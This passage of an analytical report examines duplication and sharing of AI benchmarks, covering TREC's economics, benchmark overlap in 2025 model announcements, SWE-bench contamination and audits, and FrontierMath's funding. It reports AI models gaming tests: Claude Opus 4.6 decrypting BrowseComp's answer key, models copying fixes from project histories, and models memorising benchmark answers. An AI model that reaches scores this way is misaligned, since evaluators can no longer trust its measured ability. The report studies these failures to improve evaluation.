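- A few answers dominate the total. Thirteen US search companies gave values averaging $6.5 million, or about $85 million together, and the largest single answer was $27.6 million. Without that answer, the lower ratio would fall from 3.35 to roughly 2.5.

The report is also inconsistent about costs. Its text gives total investment as $41.7 million, but its tables give about $29 million, which matches the sum of the contributions it lists. The lower figure is probably correct, since Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) also give about $29 million in a later working paper. With the higher figure, the ratios would be about 2.4 and 3.6.

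Other omissions matter more. RTI assumed that no similar programme would have appeared without NIST, although it thought another agency might eventually have created one. It counted participants' fees and travel as costs but not their labour, reasoning that they would have spent the time on research anyway. But the benefits exclude those to foreign researchers and to everyone who uses a search engine. Respondents guessed that TREC was responsible for about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, but RTI considered this too subjective to convert into dollars.

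By the reported figures, TREC lost money only if respondents overstated its value more than threefold. A bidding game could produce an error that large, but the estimate leaves out many beneficiaries, so TREC probably paid for itself.

### Why this was easier for search engines

Between 1992 and 2008, 53% of the organisations participating in TREC were universities and 33% were companies. Participation grew from 25 organisations in the first round to a peak of 117 in 2005. Many of these teams were small and could not realistically have built a large collection themselves. TREC cost about $1.5 million a year on average. Frontier AI developers are few and rich, and any of them could easily spend that much on a private test.

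Teams also wrote papers about their methods, as TREC expected, and discussed their failures at the workshop. The organisers told them not to claim to be "the best at TREC", particularly in marketing. This openness helped teams avoid repeating each other's failed research, which shared data alone does not do. A representative of one large search company told RTI that he had avoided several lines of research because other teams had already shown them to be unpromising. Frontier developers have much stronger commercial reasons to keep their failures private, and they routinely advertise their benchmark scores.

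In 2011, NIST described TREC's research as "precompetitive", but Rowe and colleagues suggest that companies may have attended fewer workshops than universities because taking part could reveal proprietary techniques. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving search research. But he told RTI that its influence on web search had weakened since the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up with the amount of data that search companies used. The largest companies still hired graduates who had trained on the shared data.

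## Developers' 2025 release announcements: how many benchmarks are shared

Frontier developers mostly choose their own tests, unlike the teams in TREC, which were all given the same one. A central provider can save work only where several developers would otherwise do the same thing, so the possible saving depends on how much their tests overlap. The best public evidence of this overlap is in developers' announcements of new models, which usually include scores on several benchmarks.

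Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected 2025 release announcements from eleven developers. They chose the developers based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and Stanford University's list of notable models. Seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). They read the press release or blog post for each of 139 model releases and recorded by hand every benchmark it highlighted, counting minor variants of a benchmark as one. They found 231 benchmarks across the 112 releases that highlighted at least one.

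Most of these benchmarks had a single user. The paper gives percentages, which translate into these counts:

| Developers that used the benchmark | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 146 | 63.2% |
| Two | 30 | 13.0% |
| Three | 23 | 10.0% |
| Four | 11 | 4.8% |
| Five | 4 | 1.7% |
| Six or more | 17 | 7.4% |

Eighty-nine benchmarks (38.5%) appeared in only one release announcement. The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of announcements. The next most common were GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% of announcements and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

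The 63.2% figure makes sharing look rarer than it is, because a benchmark used by one developer counts as much as a benchmark used by eleven. Counting each developer's use of a benchmark once gives a total of between 441 and 526 uses in the table, depending on how many developers used the last 17 benchmarks. Only 146 of those uses involve a benchmark that no other developer advertised, so roughly 70% involve a benchmark shared with at least one other developer.

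If every developer had made its own version each time, they would have needed at least 441 benchmarks instead of 231. The difference overstates how much work sharing saved, because many developers would have skipped a test rather than build it, just as most universities could not have replaced TREC. But it shows that a lot of sharing already happens without a central provider.

### Advertised tests and actual tests

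Developers can leave a benchmark out of an announcement if they did badly on it, so a benchmark that only one developer reported may have been run by eleven. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, give an example from August 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score they found on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, but Anthropic published no scores on three other programming benchmarks that OpenAI reported. The public record does not show whether Anthropic ran them.

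Agarwal and Jain also compared the reports for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and found no standard set of benchmarks that all the developers reported. Three of the four reports included BrowseComp, which tests web research. The fragmentation that Baack and colleagues found in 2025 therefore persisted, although four models are a small sample.

The one-year window also makes benchmarks look less shared than they are. About 28% of the 231 benchmarks came out during 2025, and one released in November had only a few weeks to gain a second user. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers often report more results.

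The biggest gap in the announcements is internal testing. Baack and colleagues think announcements are unlikely to show a developer's full set of tests, and companies can keep the rest secret, sometimes even when the public knows a test exists. Most of the duplicated work is probably in internal tests, since several companies sell coding assistants and each needs to check its own every day, but announcements provide no evidence for or against this.

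### Who writes the tests

Baack and colleagues also found that industry employed 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, academia 39.0%, non-profits 10.1% and government 0.4%. For benchmarks published in 2025, industry's share rose to 49.3% and academia's fell to 33.0%.

Government bodies like NIST therefore write almost none of the tests that developers advertise. They may still pay for some, because a professor with a government grant is counted under academia. The figures are also based on the number of authors rather than benchmarks, so a test with a hundred authors affects them far more than a test with three.

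"Industry" covers many companies besides the eleven developers. Only 36 of the 231 benchmarks came wholly or partly from a developer that used them on its own models, and OpenAI accounted for ten of those. Even if all 36 had a single user, 110 of the 146 single-user benchmarks would still have come entirely from someone other than the developer that used them. Any duplicated work behind those 110 fell mainly on universities and other companies. A central provider might save those groups a lot of effort, but it would save the developers little, because they already get these tests from others.

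More than half of the 36 came out in 2025, so developers may be starting to make more of their own.

### Different names, same work?

Suppose three companies each write 300 test tasks. Companies A and B both ask models to fix bugs in Python programs, and company C asks about Korean tax law. If each company advertises only its own test, all three tests count as single-user benchmarks, but only A and B have duplicated work, since one set of tasks could have served both. In the saving formula from the electricity case, *s*, the share of work that a common version replaces, is close to 1 for A and B and close to 0 for C.

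Baack and colleagues counted names, so their figures cannot separate these cases, but their categories suggest that both are common. The 231 benchmarks include tests of translation, image generation and three-dimensional orientation, which do not replace each other. But about 51 test mathematics and about 25 test coding, and some of those probably do not differ in any useful way.

*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) describes two ways to look for overlap between benchmarks. One compares the text of their questions, and the other checks whether they rank models in the same order.

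Matching text is weak evidence of duplicated work. If the same question appears word for word in two benchmarks, somebody probably saved work by reusing it. Teams that duplicate each other's work will normally write different questions about the same thing, and a search for near-identical text misses those.

Existing questions can be hard to find. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) combined 54 benchmarks into one searchable collection and used a small language model to label each question by subject. By those labels, 65.1% of the English questions were outside their benchmark's advertised subjects. For example, a general question-answering benchmark included questions about Indian currency. The labels are wrong about 13% of the time, so the true figure could be somewhat different. A team that needs questions on an unusual subject may write new ones because it doesn't know that suitable ones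 exist, and a good index could save that work.

Comparing rankings can make benchmarks look very similar. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, studied a public leaderboard that scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks. They estimated how many independent things the six scores measured with this formula:

$$ED = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

ED stands for effective dimensionality, and each λ is the share of the variation between models that lies along one independent direction. For two benchmarks with equally spread scores and a correlation of r, the shares are (1 + r)/2 and (1 − r)/2. The formula then simplifies to 2/(1 + r²), which is 2 if the benchmarks are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated.

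The leaderboard's six benchmarks were equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. Scores on two of them, the reasoning test BBH and the exam-style test MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96. By the same formula, those two are equivalent to 1.04 independent benchmarks, so the second test adds hardly any information about which model is better. *Benchmark^2* (2026) also found high correlations among most of the mathematics benchmarks it compared.

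The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro scores doesn't mean that developing both benchmarks duplicated work. Large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything, which raises correlations even between tests of different skills. Sha and Zhao found that scores on the benchmarks MATH and MuSR had a correlation of about 0.5 across all 4,576 models on a leaderboard, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. Frontier models are much closer to each other in ability than the models on that leaderboard, so tests that look interchangeable on the leaderboard may still reveal differences between them.

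Even true duplicates have some value. If a model can solve 80% of a certain kind of question, its score on 30 of them has a standard error of about 7.3 percentage points. A second set of 30 reduces this to about 5.2. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also notes that overlap between benchmarks can be desirable because it reduces random variation. But two companies get this benefit only if they pool their questions. If each keeps its set private, each pays for 30 questions and still has the larger error.

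### Waste or useful variety?

The argument that fragmentation is wasteful also rests on the work it creates for customers. If one company reports scores on five tests and its rival reports five others, a customer who wants to compare their models has to run the tests again. Even when companies report the same benchmark, they may present it as measuring different things. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Baack and colleagues conclude that developers now use highlighted benchmarks less as standard measurements than to tell a story about progress.

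None of the 231 benchmarks in the 2025 release announcements dealt with bias, potential harms or resistance to attacks, although developers often cover these in model cards. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and puts only seven in its "Popular" category. Solanke argues that the field's main problem is fragmentation rather than a shortage of tests.

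Part of that fragmentation is in the scoring. One benchmark in the catalogue measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, and another measures how often it refuses safe ones. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on both, which is the best possible result on the first and the worst on the second. Two "refusal rates" can therefore look like the same measurement even though neither test could replace the other. In the opposite case, a single benchmark reports several differently named scores from nearly the same test runs. Solanke recommends that people who assemble sets of safety tests check whether the tests cover the same failures, but does not count how many do.

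The catalogue also classes the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale. Many small projects therefore have the same problem that Open Power System Data had after its funding ended. A central body could help by maintaining the best existing tests, without writing new ones.

The main argument for variety is that many different tests are harder to game than one. If a developer gains 20 points on one benchmark by training on leaked answers, the model appears only two points better to customers who average ten benchmarks, and the odd result on one test might make someone suspicious.

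Using a variety of benchmarks also limits the damage from a bad one. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark of expert questions. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in announcements came after this report. Wide use evidently does not ensure that developers drop a faulty test, so a provider that supplied one test to everybody would need to correct it quickly.

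Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, argue that a few influential benchmarks give everyone a common reference point but also encourage developers to optimise for whatever those benchmarks measure. To estimate how concentrated influence is, they scored benchmarks from a public registry by their citations and, with less weight, by how many people had bookmarked their code. They then divided each benchmark's score among its authors' institutions. By their calculation, the top three of 424 institutions hold about 49% of all influence.

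Cebrian and colleagues' figure of 31% for the largest institution's share is doubtful because it conflicts with the concentration index they report, 0.042. The index is the sum of every institution's squared share. A 31% share would contribute 0.096 by itself, and an index of 0.042 allows no share above 21%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The general pattern is still plausible, and it fits the announcements, where a few benchmarks appear widely and most are used by only one developer.

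They also ran a simulation in which 10,000 evaluators, one after another, either published a new benchmark or chose an existing one, with a preference for popular ones. A small supply of new benchmarks was enough to spread attention widely, while penalising overused benchmarks had much less effect. If real evaluators behave like this, a central provider that discouraged others from making tests would do harm that the quality of its own test could not easily offset. But the simulation is weak evidence, because concentration already drops at a rate of about one new benchmark per run, which is hard to explain.

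Whether a variety of tests prevents gaming depends mostly on who picks them. If two companies have equally good models, and each model is equally likely to win each of ten tests, a given company has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of winning at least one. Both companies can therefore almost always advertise a victory. The choice of tests also has large effects on real leaderboards. When Sha and Zhao gave the six benchmarks random weights, the top model changed 38% of the time.

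Variety is useful when customers or an independent body choose the tests, but it makes cherry-picking easier when developers choose. Requiring every developer to report results for every test on a list drawn from many different makers would keep most of the benefit and stop developers from choosing which tests to report. This would save customers from rerunning tests but spare developers almost no question-writing. The tests would also need to be replaced regularly, because developers would soon tune their models to them.

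### Measuring the duplicated work

None of these studies recorded how long anyone spent making a test. A direct measurement would need data that only the developers and their suppliers have:

- An inventory of each developer's tests, including internal ones, with the ability, type of task, language and difficulty of each.
- The hours and money spent on each test, with separate figures for writing questions, reviewing them, building the grader and later maintenance.
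- A trial of whether one company's test can replace another's. Both companies would run several versions of a model on both tests, then check whether the tests favoured the same version and revealed the same faults.
- The time it takes to adopt a test from outside, including checking its answers and connecting it to the company's own software.

In a hypothetical example, company A spends 2,000 hours on a bug-fixing test and company B spends 1,500 hours on a similar one. The trial suggests that A's test could have replaced 60% of B's work, and adopting it would have taken B 200 hours. The avoidable duplication is then 0.6 × 1,500 − 200 = 700 hours, a fifth of the time the two companies spent.

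TREC's evaluators gave up on a calculation like this because researchers could not say what they would have spent without TREC. Frontier developers may be easier to study, since contractors' invoices would show much of the cost. But developers have good reasons not to share a list of their internal tests, because it would reveal what they are working on. A supplier that writes questions for several developers could compare their orders without such a list, but its contracts probably forbid it from publishing the result.

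## SWE-bench Verified: a free shared benchmark and its contamination

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a carefully checked programming test of 500 problems that its competitors could also use. Frontier developers reported scores on it for the next year and a half, so it is probably the closest their industry has come to a trial of central provision. OpenAI abandoned the test in February 2026 because many of the problems were faulty and models had learned some of the answers.

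### How a bug report becomes a test

The problems come from SWE-bench, a larger benchmark built mostly at Princeton University. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected bug reports and feature requests, known as issues, from the code-sharing website GitHub, along with the changes programmers had made in response.

One task involves Django, a popular Python framework for building websites:

1. An issue pointed out that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break.
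2. A programmer fixed this by replacing `$` with `\Z` in two rules for valid usernames. In Python, `$` tolerates a final line break and `\Z` does not.
3. The benchmark gives a model the issue and Django's code from just before the fix, and the model writes its own fix.
4. The harness runs tests that the model has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, for example by trying a username with a line break at the end. Others passed already and should still pass, which shows that the model hasn't broken anything else.

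Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 Python projects. They kept the accepted changes that resolved an issue and altered the project's tests, then ran the tests before and after each change. They dropped any change that didn't make at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

Programs did most of this work, so the questions were much cheaper than expert-written ones. The grading was weak because it relied on tests that the projects' programmers had written to check one particular change, not to mark other people's solutions.

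Early results gave little sign that leaked answers were a problem, but scores were so low that memorisation would have been hard to detect. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of the tasks, and most models did about as well on issues from 2023 as on older ones.

### 5,097 reviews

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous abilities, but found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, the solution had to produce a warning whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the issue.

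According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers separately rated each task on whether its description was clear and its tests were fair, and OpenAI removed the task if even one of them found a serious problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the roughly 540 that remained.

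Reviewing 1,699 tasks three times each took 5,097 reviews, about ten for every problem that OpenAI published. If ten other developers had each repeated this work, they would have needed another 50,970 reviews, or about 25,000 hours, assuming half an hour per review.

Most developers would not have been so thorough, so this is an upper limit. But if each of the ten had done only a tenth of the checking, together they would have spent about 2,500 hours, as much as OpenAI spent under the same assumption. Universities and small companies benefited too, although, as with TREC, many of them would otherwise have gone without the checking.

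OpenAI also released the ratings for all 1,699 tasks, including the rejected ones, so that anyone who disagreed with its selection could make a different one. It worked with the Princeton team on a harness that was easier to run. OpenAI needed the checks itself, so sharing them probably took little extra effort.

The checking clearly affected scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. Some of that increase came from an easier mix of problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible ones.

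### What the reviewers missed

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on the test rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the problems, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every fault they reported.

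OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which came out on 23 February, gives the result: 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws. The percentages translate into these counts:

| Fault | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests insist on a detail that the description omits | 49 | The tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses another name fails |
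| The tests check for features that the description omits | 26 | The original change fixed three issues, but the description covers one |
| Other | 7 | |

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500. Even if the other 418 had no flaws, a model that could not guess the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%, and the best models were already at 80.9%. Verified was therefore close to saturation even without contamination.

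All 82 had passed three reviews in 2024. Every developer that used the test inherited the same faults. Open Power System Data's team described this risk for errors in a central source.

### How the answers got into the models

OpenAI first noticed the contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the problem description. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 or 4.2.

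To find out how far the contamination went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received the full details of each problem and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal them, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much new information the tested model revealed, from "none" to "strong", and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

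All three models had memorised material from the benchmark. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix, including its exact condition, from a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment that a programmer had left in the code. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of the username problem and recited the description and the change from `$` to `\Z`.

OpenAI published examples but no count, so the probe doesn't show how much the leaks raised anyone's score. It does show that the leaks were widespread, and a company would have had difficulty avoiding them. Issues, fixes and release notes had been on the web for years before Verified existed, and developers train on popular code because they want models to write code well. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchChecker* that The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, contained more than 85% of the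 source projects used in six bug-fixing benchmarks.

Hiding the list of 500 problems would therefore not have kept the answers secret. A company that built its own private test from the same GitHub projects would have had much the same leak. To avoid it, the company would have to use private code or pay programmers to write new problems, and both cost far more than filtering GitHub.

Two groups have tried to measure the effect of contamination on scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the problems by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordering the code and rewriting the part near the bug without changing what it did. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise did not lower scores on problems newer than the models, so it apparently doesn't make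 the problems harder.

Some of that drop may reflect familiarity with famous projects rather than with the answers. A programmer who knows Django well would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it. But Chen and colleagues also questioned the models without showing them the code. For more than 65% of the problems, each model's answers included information it could not have got from the prompt, and for over 18%, it recalled parts of the actual fix or tests.

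Wu and colleagues instead removed the problems whose fixes were probably in the training data. On problems that take a programmer one to four hours, the success rates of the top ten entries fell by more than 20% in relative terms, such as from 50% to below 40%. However, the overall drop shrank from 40% for 2023 models to 5% for 2025 models. Newer models seem to need the leaked answers less because they can solve more of the problems without them.

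OpenAI went further and concluded that improvements on Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world ability. That conclusion is probably too strong for the whole period, given Wu and colleagues' results. But the best models were often only a point or two apart by then, so even a small advantage from memorization could determine which ranked first.

### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in 2025. Its problems are longer, with reference solutions averaging 107 lines across four files. To try to prevent contamination, Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) took public problems only from projects with "copyleft" licences and bought private code from startups. Copyleft licences require people who distribute software based on the code to share it on the same terms, which the researchers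 hoped would deter companies from training on it.

The benchmark has 731 public problems, 858 in a held-out set and 276 from the startups' code. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems and 15.7% of the startup ones. The gap could be a sign of leakage, but the startup problems may also be harder.

The licences seem to have helped somewhat. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder leaks in Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Even so, frontier models' scores on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Deng and colleagues report a best score of 43.6% in September 2025 for models given detailed requirements, so some of the increase may come from differences in how people ran the test.

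OpenAI then audited Pro. Software flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious, and these were reviewed in two separate ways. In the first review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 problems were judged broken (27.4% of the public set). In the second, five engineers looked at each problem and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of "~30%". Nobody examined the other 445 problems as closely, so the true share could be higher.

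OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro on 8 July 2026, after four and a half months as its preferred test, and did not name a successor. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* confirms the date.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike Pro. In an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. When the firm replaced Pro with another test in mid-June, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.8.

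But Artificial Analysis had its own reason for the change. Some models copied solutions from the project histories that came with the problems. Other people had also found faulty tasks months earlier, so OpenAI's self-interest does not seem to explain the audit's result.

### Many people repaired the same test

The first of those warnings, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, came the day after OpenAI recommended Pro. It describes an audit of 100 random problems, done with help from Claude. In many cases the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one, the tests required the program to report, incorrectly, that 3 is in the list 5, 3.14159, 4. A commenter on the post had separately audited the entire set.

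Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, included Pro in a much larger survey. That makes at least four audits of one benchmark in a few months:

| Auditor | Problems covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | 100 | Weak tests were the most common fault |
| Commenter on that post | The whole set | 15–24% unsolvable |
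| Wang and colleagues | 731 | 85 with major faults, 142 with minor ones |
| OpenAI | 731 | 200 or 249 broken, depending on the reviewers |

Some repeated auditing is useful because auditors disagree. But OpenAI's engineers made 1,430 reviews of the 286 suspicious problems, and *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that the company did not publish its verdict on each problem. OpenAI had released every rating in 2024, but this time another developer that wants to drop the same broken problems has to find them again.

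Developers also dealt with leaks separately. Anthropic screened Verified, Pro and a multilingual version for memorised problems when it released Claude Opus 4.7. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) altered Pro's official test environment so that models could not read the answers in the project history. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had to fix problems in the software it used to run Pro, but it shared the fixes (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*).

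SWE-bench Pro is free to download, but getting a trustworthy score from it takes all this work. In the saving formula from the electricity case, the work is part of *a*, the cost to each user of adopting the shared version.

### What a short life does to the saving

If a shared test wears out sooner than private ones would, users have to pay for a new edition more often. Dividing each side of the formula by its lifetime gives the saving per year:

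$$\text{yearly saving} = \frac{s \cdot n \cdot c}{L_p} - \frac{C + n \cdot a}{L_s}$$

Here $L_p$ is how many years a private test remains useful, and $L_s$ is the same for the shared one. With the electricity section's invented figures and s = 1, the 11 private tests cost $4.4 million in total and the shared one $1.24 million, including adoption. The results then depend on how long each lasts:

| Life of private tests | Life of shared test | Saving per year |
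|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | $1.05 million |
| 3 years | 18 months | $0.64 million |
| 3 years | 1 year | $0.23 million |
| 3 years | 8 months | −$0.39 million |
| 8 months | 8 months | $4.74 million |

At these costs, sharing saves money if the shared test lasts at least 28% as long as the private ones, or about ten months if the private ones last three years. Verified lasted 18 months between its release and OpenAI's withdrawal, so a test like it would still save money. Sharing would not save money if the test lasted only eight months, the time scores on Pro took to rise from 23.3% to 80.3%.

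The assumption that a private test lasts three years may well be too generous. Private tests also saturate as models improve, and a company's own engineers can unintentionally tune a model to them. If private tests last only eight months too, sharing saves far more, because every company would otherwise have to pay for new questions that often.

How much work sharing saves depends on why a test stops being useful. Contamination reduces the saving because it shortens the life of a public test more than that of a private one. Saturation increases the saving because it shortens the life of both. SWE-bench Pro's short life is weaker evidence against sharing than it seems, because OpenAI withdrew its support over faulty problems. A private test built the same way would have had the same faults, and fewer outsiders would have been able to notice them.

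Developers appear to be moving towards private tests. Ganhotra lists several from 2026, including OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", an internal coding evaluation at Anthropic and a benchmark from the coding company Cursor. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on OpenAI's test, but OpenAI did not disclose what the test contained. These companies may each be paying for similar questions, but outsiders can't compare the questions to check.

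Other companies have built new tests and published scores for models from different developers. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, asked maintainers of open-source projects to write detailed marking criteria for its FrontierCode series. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the best score among the models listed fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5% on the new one. Cognition had to produce a new version to gain this extra time before the test saturates.

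### Making a public test last longer

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended putting passwords on test files and using canary strings. A *canary string* is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's maker puts in its files so that developers can find and delete those files in their training data. Canary strings take little effort and are worth using, but they rely on every developer to run the search and on everyone who copies a question to copy the string too. They also don't help with the original GitHub pages, which have no canary.

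Passwords have a different weakness, because a model with internet access can get the password to any test that is open to everyone. BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of web research, has an encrypted answer key. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers by itself, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents. Encryption does stop training software from collecting readable answers by accident.

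In a correction to the model's system card, Anthropic counted 11 problems that a team of Claude agents had solved in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still got eight right, so their BrowseComp score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. This is reassuring only because Anthropic had software for detecting such solutions and had just improved it. Every other developer that uses BrowseComp now needs something similar.

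Fresh problems protect better against training on the answers. Jimenez and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that their method could keep producing new tasks with little human effort, and at least two projects, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, now add tasks continually. Chen and colleagues' results with disguised problems suggest that this works, since models did not depend on familiar names in problems newer than the models.

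Maintaining quality is difficult. Wang and colleagues ran the same automated audit on both benchmarks and found major faults in 21 of Verified's 500 problems (4%) and in 70 of the 200 they checked from SWE-bench-Live (35%). OpenAI needed about ten human reviews for each problem it kept, so a provider that added 100 equally well-checked problems every three months would need about 4,000 reviews a year. TREC had the same continuing expense with its annual queries, except that here the reviewers are software engineers.

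Automated audits could reduce that expense. In Wang and colleagues' system, one AI agent collects a problem's description, tests and reference solution in a standard format. Another inspects them and rates each fault, giving the top rating only to faults that make a problem practically unsolvable. The system found major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. People checked a sample of 56 major faults, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%.

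But the system misses many faults. It found major faults in 21 of Verified's problems, while OpenAI's engineers found 82 flawed problems after reviewing only part of the set. The system does better when it can also read records of models attempting the problems. It used such records to find 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, another programming benchmark, had independently decided to fix.

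For now, these tools are probably best used to select problems for human review. OpenAI's filter did this for Pro. It sent only 286 of the 731 problems to five engineers each, which avoided 2,225 reviews.

Cheaper audits also help makers of private tests, but a public test gains more from each audit because all its users can share one list of faults. In the invented example, if a $100,000 repair kept the shared test useful for 18 months instead of eight, the yearly loss of $0.39 million would become a saving of about $0.57 million. This works only if the test stopped being useful because of its faults, since a repair can't remove answers from a model already trained on them.

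Wang and colleagues have published all the faults they found across 168 benchmarks, but someone still has to correct the official copies. The commenter who audited all of SWE-bench Pro reported the faults to its maintainers and got no reply.

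## FrontierMath: a benchmark funded by one of the developers it tests

Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, kept almost all the questions in its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath unpublished so that developers could not pick them up from the web, as they had done with the answers to SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, received most of the questions and solutions, and its competitors did not. Any developer can get a FrontierMath score, but only OpenAI can look up the questions its models got wrong.

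### Hard questions with short answers

Epoch AI was assembling FrontierMath by September 2024, when it hired the mathematician Elliot Glazer, according to Scientific American. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. They signed confidentiality agreements and had to keep the problems out of emails and online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

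A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The main set covers Tiers 1 to 3, and Tier 4 adds a few dozen exceptionally difficult problems. Every problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. A far easier question of this kind is how many ways 32 dominoes can cover a chessboard. The answer, 12,988,816, is almost impossible to guess, but a computer can instantly compare a submitted answer with it.

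This format saves experts from reading long proofs, but it gives full marks for a right answer reached in an unintended way. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes how one problem writer found that models had solved two of his problems with numerical shortcuts. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently avoided much of the work on another problem by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's writer didn't know about.

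Many of the problems also had mistakes. Epoch AI put the error rate at 7% at release and repeated that figure in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). In June 2026 it corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Only twelve problems are public, so outsiders had little chance of finding these errors. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since the public part of SWE-bench Pro also had many faults, but at least four groups could audit that benchmark without permission.

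### Who paid, and who could see the questions

Epoch AI did not mention OpenAI when it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Its contract barred it from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission, which OpenAI gave only shortly before announcing its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI advertised a FrontierMath score of 25.2% for o3, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A revised version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support, but Epoch AI still had not explained who owned the questions.

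Epoch AI clarified OpenAI's role in FrontierMath in January 2025, after contributors and others complained. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the questions or answers.

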